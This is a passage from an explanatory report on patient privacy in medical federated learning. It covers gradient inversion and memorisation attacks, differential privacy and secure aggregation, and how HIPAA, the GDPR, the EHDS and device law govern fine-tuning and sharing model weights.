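In federated learning, hospitals send updates to a server, and an update based on one patient can reveal that patient's data exactly. In a logistic regression, the slope of one patient's loss for the intercept is the predicted risk minus the outcome. The slope for each coefficient is that difference times the patient's value for that input. Suppose a 70-year-old with a creatinine of 3.0 dies after a predicted risk of 20%. The slopes are −0.8 for the intercept, −56 for age and −2.4 for creatinine. Anyone who sees them can divide the last two by −0.8 to recover 70 and 3.0. If the hospital first adds up the slopes of 100 patients, the same division gives only a blend of their values.

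For neural networks, the attacker usually has to guess a patient's inputs, calculate the update they would produce, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. Early demonstrations recovered recognisable images, but mostly from simple networks and small batches. *Dealing Doubt* (2024) notes that these attacks work poorly against federated averaging, where each update combines many training steps. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that the threat to practical systems is limited.

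Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested modern image networks under conditions that favoured the attacker, who saw an update from a single image and knew its label. Only one of five networks gave a partial reconstruction with recognisable structure. They also tested whether trying to match the update would lead an attacker's guess towards the true image in three networks that locate objects in images. When the networks trained in their normal mode, the best of ten random changes to the guess matched the update better than a step towards the true image about 90% of the time.

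This is good evidence that reconstruction is harder than the early attacks suggested, but it covers only images and a server that follows the rules. A dishonest server can do much more. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a server that adds a layer to the network to calculate the text of reports directly from the updates. Accuracy fell as batches grew from 64 to 256 text segments, but the attack still worked.

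Tables of laboratory results and vital signs may be no safer than images. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents an attack that recovers tabular records exactly, even from large batches. Sending fewer parameters does not guarantee privacy either. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) presents a reconstruction attack on updates from LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices.

*Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) rebuilt patients' faces from the features a network had calculated. Some of the images were imperfect, but even a poor reconstruction may identify a patient with a rare disease if their appearance is very unusual. Hospitals should therefore treat shared features as patient data.

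### What generative models repeat

A model that outputs only a risk can reproduce little of a patient's record, but a foundation model can reproduce much more because it generates the next event or word. Memorisation is hard to distinguish from good prediction, since a model that predicts insulin for a patient with diabetes may have learned nothing about that particular person.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a model trained on the MIMIC-IV hospital records. It predicted sensitive infections with an AUROC of 0.548 when given only a patient's age, and 0.742 with the first 50 codes from the record. Much of the increase could be ordinary medical inference, but some predictions were harder to explain. For example, 31% of the records the model generated for a 48-year-old included alcohol abuse, though its input contained little about the patient except a history of falls.

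In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation by adding a random label, A or B, to each of 228,508 patients' records before training. Nothing else in the record predicts the label, so a model can recover it only by memorising. The AUROC for recovering the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, equivalent to chance, for others, which indicates weak but real memorisation. They also prompted the model with just enough of a record to make it unique. The model generated a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients with depression and 16.8% for similar patients outside the training data, so being in the training data did not make the diagnosis more likely to appear.

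By contrast, label recovery was perfect for a model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, report that such a model also reproduced training patients' records almost perfectly when prompted with enough of each record. A careful small hospital would stop training much earlier, but these results show why it should test a generator before sharing synthetic records.

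Models trained on clinical notes can leak far more. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a language model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients. They then tested how well an attacker could recover six sensitive diagnoses, and compared the results with those for similar patients outside the training data:

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
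|---|---|---|
| Public facts such as age, sex and occupation | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth and details of the latest appointment | 0.739 | 0.223 |

With appointment details, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. A receptionist, or a relative who has seen an appointment reminder, could know enough to try this. Copying alone is a poor measure of harm because 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of normal findings.

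These results are close to a worst case, because the researchers left names in the notes, chose only patients with sensitive diagnoses and made three training passes through the data. But *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also reports leakage in a more ordinary setting. After fine-tuning on 10,000 inpatient records to predict diagnoses, the models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information.

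### Limiting any one patient's influence

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a hospital releases. Let M be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stronger. The number δ (delta) allows a small probability of failure, and researchers usually set it no higher than one divided by the number of records. If δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a patient was in the training data by at most e^ε:

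| ε | Largest change in the odds | If the attacker starts at 50% | If the attacker starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,980 times | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee still allows an attacker to be nearly certain that a patient was in the training data, so any real protection has to be measured by testing attacks on the model.

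The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has five records and ε is 1 for each, the limit for the patient can be as high as ε = 5, or a factor of 148. In the audit by Knolle and colleagues, the attack did better against some patients than the limit for a single record allows. They recommend setting the limit per patient instead. Releasing several models weakens protection in the same way, because their ε values add up.

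The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, review 74 studies of differential privacy and describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random batch of patients.
2. Calculate the slopes of the loss separately for each patient.
3. If a patient's list of slopes is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
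4. Combine the clipped slopes and add random noise to each one.
5. Update the model with the noisy result, and repeat.

For example, slopes of 3 and 4 have a combined length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If C is 1, clipping divides both slopes by 5, reducing them to 0.6 and 0.8. A separate calculation tracks how much ε the training has used so far.

### What the noise costs

The added noise affects small samples most. If the noise added to the sum of the slopes has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.02 for a batch of 50 patients and 0.001 for a batch of 1,000. A small hospital can fill large batches only by reusing the same patients many times, which uses up ε faster.

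The review by Mohammadi and colleagues includes these results, shown as AUROCs:

| Data | No protection | Stronger protection | Weaker protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.897 | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0.997 | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) | 0.993 (ε = 8) |
| Tabular patient data | 0.98 | 0.70 (ε = 1) | 0.92 (ε = 10) |
| Generated health records | 0.800 | 0.661 (ε = 1) | 0.678 (ε = 10) |
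| Chest X-rays, using LoRA | 0.99 | 0.965 (ε = 2) | 0.98 (ε = 10) |

The losses on tabular data and health records are worrying because most models that predict death or sepsis use this kind of data. But the tabular study added noise differently from DP-SGD, so its large loss may not apply to a network trained with the steps above.

Differential privacy may reduce a model's accuracy less when the model is tested at a new hospital than when it is tested where it was trained. In a chest X-ray study that moved models between institutions, AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 without differential privacy and from 0.67 to 0.89 with it, at an ε of about 1. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the added noise may stop a network from fitting local patterns too closely. That would be useful for models intended for other hospitals, but it needs testing on intensive care records.

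There is much less evidence on calibration. In one survival model, the integrated Brier score, which reflects both ranking and calibration, worsened from 17 to 21 at ε = 1 and to 18 at ε = 8. A target hospital could correct some of this by recalibrating the model on its own patients. Recalibration uses none of the source patients' records, so it would not weaken their privacy guarantee. The local patients would have no formal guarantee, but an intercept and slope fitted to 500 people reveal very little about any one of them.

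Only five of the reviewed studies examined how the loss of accuracy from privacy protection differs between groups of patients, and the results varied with the task. In a speech study, the added noise reduced accuracy more for some age groups than for others. Clipping is one likely reason. Patients whom the model predicts badly tend to produce the largest gradients, so clipping reduces their influence most, and they often belong to small groups. They are also the most exposed to membership inference, so the patients who most need protection may lose the most accuracy.

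Training fewer parameters should help, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, while clipping limits each patient's contribution to the same maximum length however many are trained. In Wang, Peng and colleagues' monitor-signal network, full fine-tuning changed about 136 times as many parameters as LoRA, so with the same settings its noise would be about 12 times as long.

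The LoRA result in the table, a loss of 0.025 at ε = 2, fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because the table has no full fine-tuning result on the same data. The evidence for starting from a pretrained network is clearer. In one X-ray study, networks trained from scratch with DP-SGD learned nothing useful, while pretrained ones stayed fairly accurate. For a small hospital, the most promising option is probably to start with a pretrained encoder and train only LoRA matrices or an output layer, adding noise during training. The privacy guarantee would then cover the hospital's own patients but not those in the pretraining data.

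### Hiding updates from the server

Secure aggregation lets a server add up hospitals' updates without seeing any of them individually. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the updates for one parameter are 0.30 at hospital A, −0.10 at B and 0.10 at C. The random numbers are 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 7 for B and C:

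| Hospital | Real update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 + 5 + 2 = 7.30 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.10 − 5 + 7 = 1.90 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 − 2 − 7 = −8.90 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With secure aggregation, the server learns only the total of the hospitals' updates. This makes reconstruction harder because the total mixes information from patients at every hospital. If only two hospitals take part, their updates are not protected from each other, because each hospital can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. *Dealing Doubt* also warns that a dishonest server can defeat secure aggregation by tampering with the model.

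Hiding updates also makes it harder to catch a faulty or malicious hospital. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* tests secure aggregation as a defence against membership inference, and taking the median of the updates as a defence against corrupted data. A server that receives only the total of the updates can't calculate their median, so combining the two defences would require a more complex protocol.

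Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. A hospital could send encrypted patient data to an outside supplier and get back a predicted risk that only the hospital can read. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) notes that this does not reduce accuracy but becomes hard to scale for data with many dimensions. Its method therefore encrypts a compact summary of each image. Secure multiparty computation, a related approach, lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs.

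None of these techniques changes what the finished model contains. Even if hospitals encrypt their updates during training, anyone who can query the model can still attempt membership inference, and a generative model can still repeat a training record. Protecting patients from the people who use the model requires differential privacy or strict limits on access.

Secure aggregation can reduce the noise needed for differential privacy. Suppose 16 hospitals want to protect their updates with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If the server can read each update, every hospital has to add the full amount, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √16 = 4. If the server can read only the total, each hospital can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 1. This works only if the hospitals add their share of the noise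 and don't share information to remove it.

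## What does the law allow hospitals to share and to change?

In both the United States and the European Union, a hospital can usually adapt a model using its own patients' data without asking each patient for permission. Sharing the adapted model is harder because privacy law protects information about identifiable patients, and neither jurisdiction has a fixed rule on whether model weights contain such information. Medical device law also affects whether the hospital may change the model at all.

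### Using and sharing records under HIPAA

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It restricts how they use health information that identifies a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one.

A hospital may use this information without the patient's authorisation for treatment, payment and its own "health care operations". These operations include quality improvement, as long as its main purpose is not to produce generalisable knowledge. Research is a systematic investigation designed to produce or contribute to such knowledge.

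Whether a project counts as operations or research depends on its purpose, not its method. A hospital that fine-tunes a sepsis model to improve its own alerts is carrying out operations. If it runs the same training mainly to find out, for the benefit of other hospitals, whether LoRA works better than full fine-tuning, it is doing research and normally needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the privacy risk is minimal and that the study needs both the waiver and the records to be practicable.

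The operations route mostly ends at the hospital's door. A hospital may give another hospital identifiable records for the other's quality work only if both have a relationship with the patient. Pooled training on several hospitals' patients therefore usually relies on research permission or on one of these routes:

| Route | What the hospital removes | Conditions on the recipient |
|---|---|---|
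| Listed identifiers ("Safe Harbor") | 18 kinds of identifier, including names, all dates except the year and most places smaller than a state | None |
| Expert judgement ("Expert Determination") | Whatever an expert considers necessary | Any that the expert's finding depends on |
| Limited data set | Names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but dates, towns and postcodes can stay | A signed data use agreement, and use only for research, public health or operations |

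The expert must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone. According to Physicians Practice's *New HIPAA Guidance*, the expert needs no particular degree, but regulators can examine their training and experience. According to Mondaq, the hospital doesn't have to ask for a data use agreement when it shares de-identified records, but it does when it shares a limited data set.

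A limited data set suits intensive care data best because it can keep the exact date and time of every test. Under Safe Harbor, developers can replace dates with hours since admission, but then they can't tell whether a patient was admitted before or after a treatment changed within the same year. Safe Harbor also requires removing identifiers from clinical notes, which takes much more work than deleting a column of names.

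### Are model weights health information under HIPAA?

HIPAA protects information in any form, so a model's weights are not exempt just because they are numbers. But the official guidance, HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), is about records and predates the models discussed here.

Safe Harbor is poorly suited to model weights because it can discourage hospitals from testing whether their models expose patients. A weights file has no name or date columns to delete, but Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. A hospital that tests its model and finds a few exposed patients might have that knowledge, while one that never tests would not.

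Expert judgement makes more sense because an expert can try to identify patients from the actual file, using what its recipient is likely to know, and record the result. A logistic regression with 14 coefficients fitted to thousands of patients should pass this test easily, but a language model trained on identifiable notes might well fail, because researchers have measured leakage in such models.

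A hospital can give a supplier identifiable records under a "business associate" contract, and the supplier can use them to recalibrate or fine-tune that hospital's copy of the model. The supplier can't freely reuse them to improve the product it sells to other customers. The contract may let it de-identify the records and then use them for that purpose, so a hospital should check for that clause before signing.

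### Health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A hospital needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as a public hospital's official duties. The GDPR generally bans the use of health data, so the hospital also needs an exception to use it. The exceptions include explicit consent, providing and managing health care, protecting public health, and scientific research.

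Most of these exceptions depend partly on EU or national law, and member states can add their own conditions. A hospital in one country may be able to fine-tune a model without consent while a hospital in another may not. The draft research guidelines of April 2026 will not remove this variation, because they do not cover national research law or the specific rules on health data (Inside Privacy, *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research*, 2026).

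### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out when a trained model qualifies. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Regulators should decide case by case, and two things must both be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

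- someone extracts that person's data from the model itself
- someone obtains it, deliberately or not, by querying the model.

Because the wording is "any data subject", an average attack AUROC of 0.51 would not show that a model is anonymous. Attacks that fail on average can still expose a few patients, so a hospital would need to look at its most exposed patients separately.

The EDPB accepts that the testing a model needs depends on who can access it, so regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one on a public website. They should look for tests against membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data, and for records of who ran the tests and how. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers. A hospital that cannot document its claim of anonymity may be breaking the GDPR's accountability rule for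 that reason alone.

Under the opinion, a hospital that receives a model whose weights still contain personal data should check that the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not make its later use unlawful.

### The 2025 ruling on pseudonymised data

Hospitals often pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's highest court had to decide whether such data is personal for a recipient without the key. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and sent them to a consultancy with codes instead of names.

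The EU Court of Justice held that whether data is personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people in it, as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* summarises. The same file can be personal data for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. The sender must still tell the people concerned who will receive their data, because that duty depends on whether the data is personal for the sender when it is collected.

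The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, apply the ruling to a hospital that sends a research institute extracts from patient records that do not by themselves identify anyone. If the institute decides independently what to do with the extracts, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. If it only follows the hospital's instructions, the extracts are personal data for the institute whenever they are personal data for the hospital.

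By the same reasoning, if a hospital could trace a federated update to a patient, the update would also be personal data for a company that averages updates on the hospitals' instructions. The company's lack of patient records wouldn't make the update anonymous.

Two other points in the draft limit how far hospitals can rely on the ruling. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equal to a legal ban, so the protection must be mainly technical. If the recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who could identify the patients, it is personal data for the recipient too.

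The draft gives a helpful example of an ordinary prediction, in which a bank uses old loan records to predict that a new applicant will not repay. This reveals something about the applicant, but it does not make the old records personal data, because the prediction comes from a general pattern. Likewise, a model that gives a new patient a 30% risk of death reveals nothing in particular about the patients whose records were used to train it.

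The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference depends on one person's record by comparing the results with and without that record. The audit by Knolle and colleagues made essentially this comparison, which takes a lot of computation for a large network but is feasible for a regression or an output layer. An attack counts as successful even if it works on only one person, provided the attacker can tell which result is right. A method that happens to be correct for one patient in 2,000, but doesn't show which one, would not count.

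Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the details may still change.

### The GDPR amendment that has not passed

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the negotiating position the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 would keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation.

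Their text would also state that developers can rely on "legitimate interest", one of the ordinary legal bases, to train AI on personal data without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says many developers already do this, although its legality is disputed. Hospitals would gain only modestly, because health data needs two justifications and legitimate interest supplies only one. White reports that the member states also want to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. That change could matter more to hospitals.

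None of this is law yet, so as of December 2026 hospitals must still follow the existing GDPR. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU regulation that will open hospital records to researchers and developers through public bodies called health data access bodies. A developer will apply to one of these bodies for a permit, which can cover training and testing algorithms. Hospitals will have to supply the data, but patients can opt out.

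The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025, but its main duties start later. SPMS (2025), the digital services agency of Portugal's health ministry, lists milestones in March 2027, 2029 and 2031, among others:

- By March 2027, the Commission must adopt many of the detailed rules.
- In March 2029, the rules on reusing data start to apply to most kinds of health data, including hospital records.
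- In March 2031, they extend to further kinds, such as genetic data.

Developers will work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyse records but not copy them out. They may take away only non-personal results. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* describes guidance from TEHDAS2, a project of EU countries preparing for the new system, that limits users to extracting aggregated or anonymous results. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 4% of an organisation's worldwide turnover.

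A trained model may therefore leave the environment if it counts as anonymous under the EDPB's test. An intercept and slope fitted to thousands of patients should pass. A large network would need attack tests first, and if it failed, developers could use it only inside the environment, not in patient care. Training with differential privacy would strengthen the case for release but make the model somewhat less accurate.

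The European Health Data Space (EHDS) gives access to other hospitals' records. A hospital that uses its own patients' records to adapt a model for their care doesn't need an EHDS permit, but it still has to follow the GDPR.

### One model under both laws

Suppose a hospital receives a model, fine-tunes it on 2,000 of its own patients and wants to return the improved weights to the developer:

| Step | United States | European Union |
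|---|---|---|
| Receive the model | Usually no patient permission needed | Check that the developer trained it lawfully, unless the model is anonymous |
| Fine-tune it for local care | Health care operations, so no patient authorisation | Two justifications, any national conditions and usually a written impact assessment |
| Return the weights | An expert finds a very small risk of identification | Show that the risk is insignificant for each of the 2,000 patients, or justify sharing personal data |

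The last step depends heavily on how much of the model the hospital changed. Among the documents that the EDPB would like regulators to check is the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters. The monitor-signal network of Wang, Peng and colleagues gives an idea of the range:

| What the hospital returns | Numbers fitted to local patients | Numbers per patient |
|---|---|---|
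| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.001 |
| New output layer | 513 | 0.26 |
| LoRA matrices and output layer | 197,121 | 99 |
| Whole network | 26.8 million | 13,400 |

The whole network has 13,400 parameters per patient, which gives it ample room to memorise patient data, though it may not have done so. A low ratio of parameters to patients does not prove safety, since attacks on LoRA updates exist.

In the US, the expert would focus on what the developer could do with the weights. Membership inference starts from a patient's record, so it would be hard for a developer in another state with no access to the hospital's records. If the developer is a neighbouring hospital, it may have treated many of the same people and already hold the records needed for the attack.

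If the expert can't certify the weights, the hospital could seek patients' authorisation, or treat the transfer as research and ask a board for a waiver. It might also argue that the weights are a limited data set because they list no direct identifiers, and send them under a data use agreement. That argument is plausible but untested, and it would be weak for a model that can repeat names from clinical notes. If the weights contain protected information, accepting money or a discount for them could count as selling health information, which usually requires each patient's authorisation.

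In the EU, the hospital also has to consider what the developer will do next, including who could download the model if the developer will probably publish it. If the weights contain personal data, the hospital needs both justifications again to share them, and the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply if they are sent outside the EU. In any case, the hospital should already have told patients which people or organisations might receive their data.

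The simplest solution in both systems is often for the hospital to send less back to the developer. It could keep its fine-tuned network and return only its local AUROC, calibration slope and intercept. The developer could see from these measures that the model needs work, but would still have to improve it.

### Changing a medical device in the United States

Medical device law, rather than privacy law, can limit whether a hospital may use its adapted model on patients. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many prediction models as medical devices. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, but only if the doctors can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from patient monitors.

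A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeating this for every hospital would make local adaptation impractical. Since late 2022, US law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves certain future changes together with the device. The FDA's guidance, first issued in final form in December 2024, asks for three parts:

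1. a description of the planned changes
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The guidance explicitly allows local adaptations, which differ between hospitals, as well as global ones that go to every user. The plan must state which changes are local and whether they happen automatically. Changes have to be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use.

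A short recalibration plan might allow a new intercept and slope fitted to at least 500 local patients, followed by a check on the next 1,900. The manufacturer would accept the update if observed outcomes were between 0.8 and 1.25 times the expected number, and restore the old version otherwise. At an outcome rate of 5%, a model that is right on average would pass about 97% of the time. The update can't change how the model ranks patients, so there would be little need to test the ranking again.

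Fine-tuning can change how a model ranks patients by risk, and it can improve predictions for most patients while harming a small group. A plan for fine-tuning would need to include tests of AUROC, the calibration slope and performance in important patient groups. Many intensive care units would need years to check the slope alone.

Continuous updating is the most demanding option because the manufacturer has to show in advance that an automatic process will detect bad data, reject a harmful update and restore the previous version. This would be very difficult if outcomes arrived a year late.

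The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so it does not give hospitals a general right to retrain models they have bought. A hospital can choose any setting that the device's instructions allow, such as an alert threshold within a stated range. If the hospital changes the model's weights on its own, the FDA could treat it as a manufacturer. The supplier's contract may also forbid the change.

### Changing a medical device in the European Union

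The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to pass an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. Manufacturers must tell the notified body about substantial changes, and for some devices they need its approval first. The regulation has no formal equivalent of the FDA's plan. A hospital that changes a device in a way that may affect the device's compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties.

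An exemption covers devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital must document its work, manage quality and show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs as well. It also must not transfer the device to another legal entity. A hospital could therefore use this exemption to fine-tune a model, but not to supply the result to a neighbouring hospital for use on patients there.

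The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that a notified body must assess. A change is a "substantial modification" if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a hospital that makes such a change becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A change that the provider described in advance and the original assessment covered does not count as substantial, even in a system that keeps learning in use. This is close to the FDA's approach.

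These duties do not apply yet. On 7 May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them, as Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes, and the change has been in force since July. The new dates, which The National Law Review gives in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Device law already applies in full.

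The two systems put roughly the same burden on each kind of update:

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold within the instructions | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
| New intercept and slope | Simple to include in a change plan | Manufacturer documents it, and may need to consult the notified body |
| Fine-tuning | Full testing at each site under a plan, or probably a new submission | Notified body probably needs to assess the change or the procedure for making it |
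| Continuous updating | Plan must also cover automatic checks and reversal | The AI Act will allow planned changes, but device law has no matching procedure |

### Is privacy law the main obstacle?

Some organisations say the law obstructs international sharing of health data. Atlantic Council (2026) argues that moving European health data abroad for pooled global datasets is "now a legal liability", and that the EU is pushing developers towards local storage and federated systems. *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), a report by Europe's science academies, found that stalled data transfers affected more than 5,000 health projects between European countries and the US National Institutes of Health in 2019. A 2023 agreement made transfers to certified US companies easier, but public agencies and most non-profit hospitals can't join it.

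One argument for blaming cost and local caution is that hospitals often skip checks the law allows. Under HIPAA, testing a model on a hospital's own patients counts as ordinary health care operations. Yet *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that only 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that had high operating margins or built their own models were more likely to have done these checks. That pattern suggests a shortage of money and skilled staff more than a legal barrier.

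Project reports agree, since the federations described earlier left records in place but still cost each hospital staff time and equipment.

The two explanations seem to apply to different methods. Privacy law is probably the larger obstacle to pooling identifiable records across borders, and it matters least for recalibration, where nothing has to leave the hospital. Returning fine-tuned weights falls in between, because the law may allow it, but only after tests that a small hospital has no staff to run. The legal uncertainty is also a burden for that hospital, which would spend less by refusing to share than by hiring an expert.
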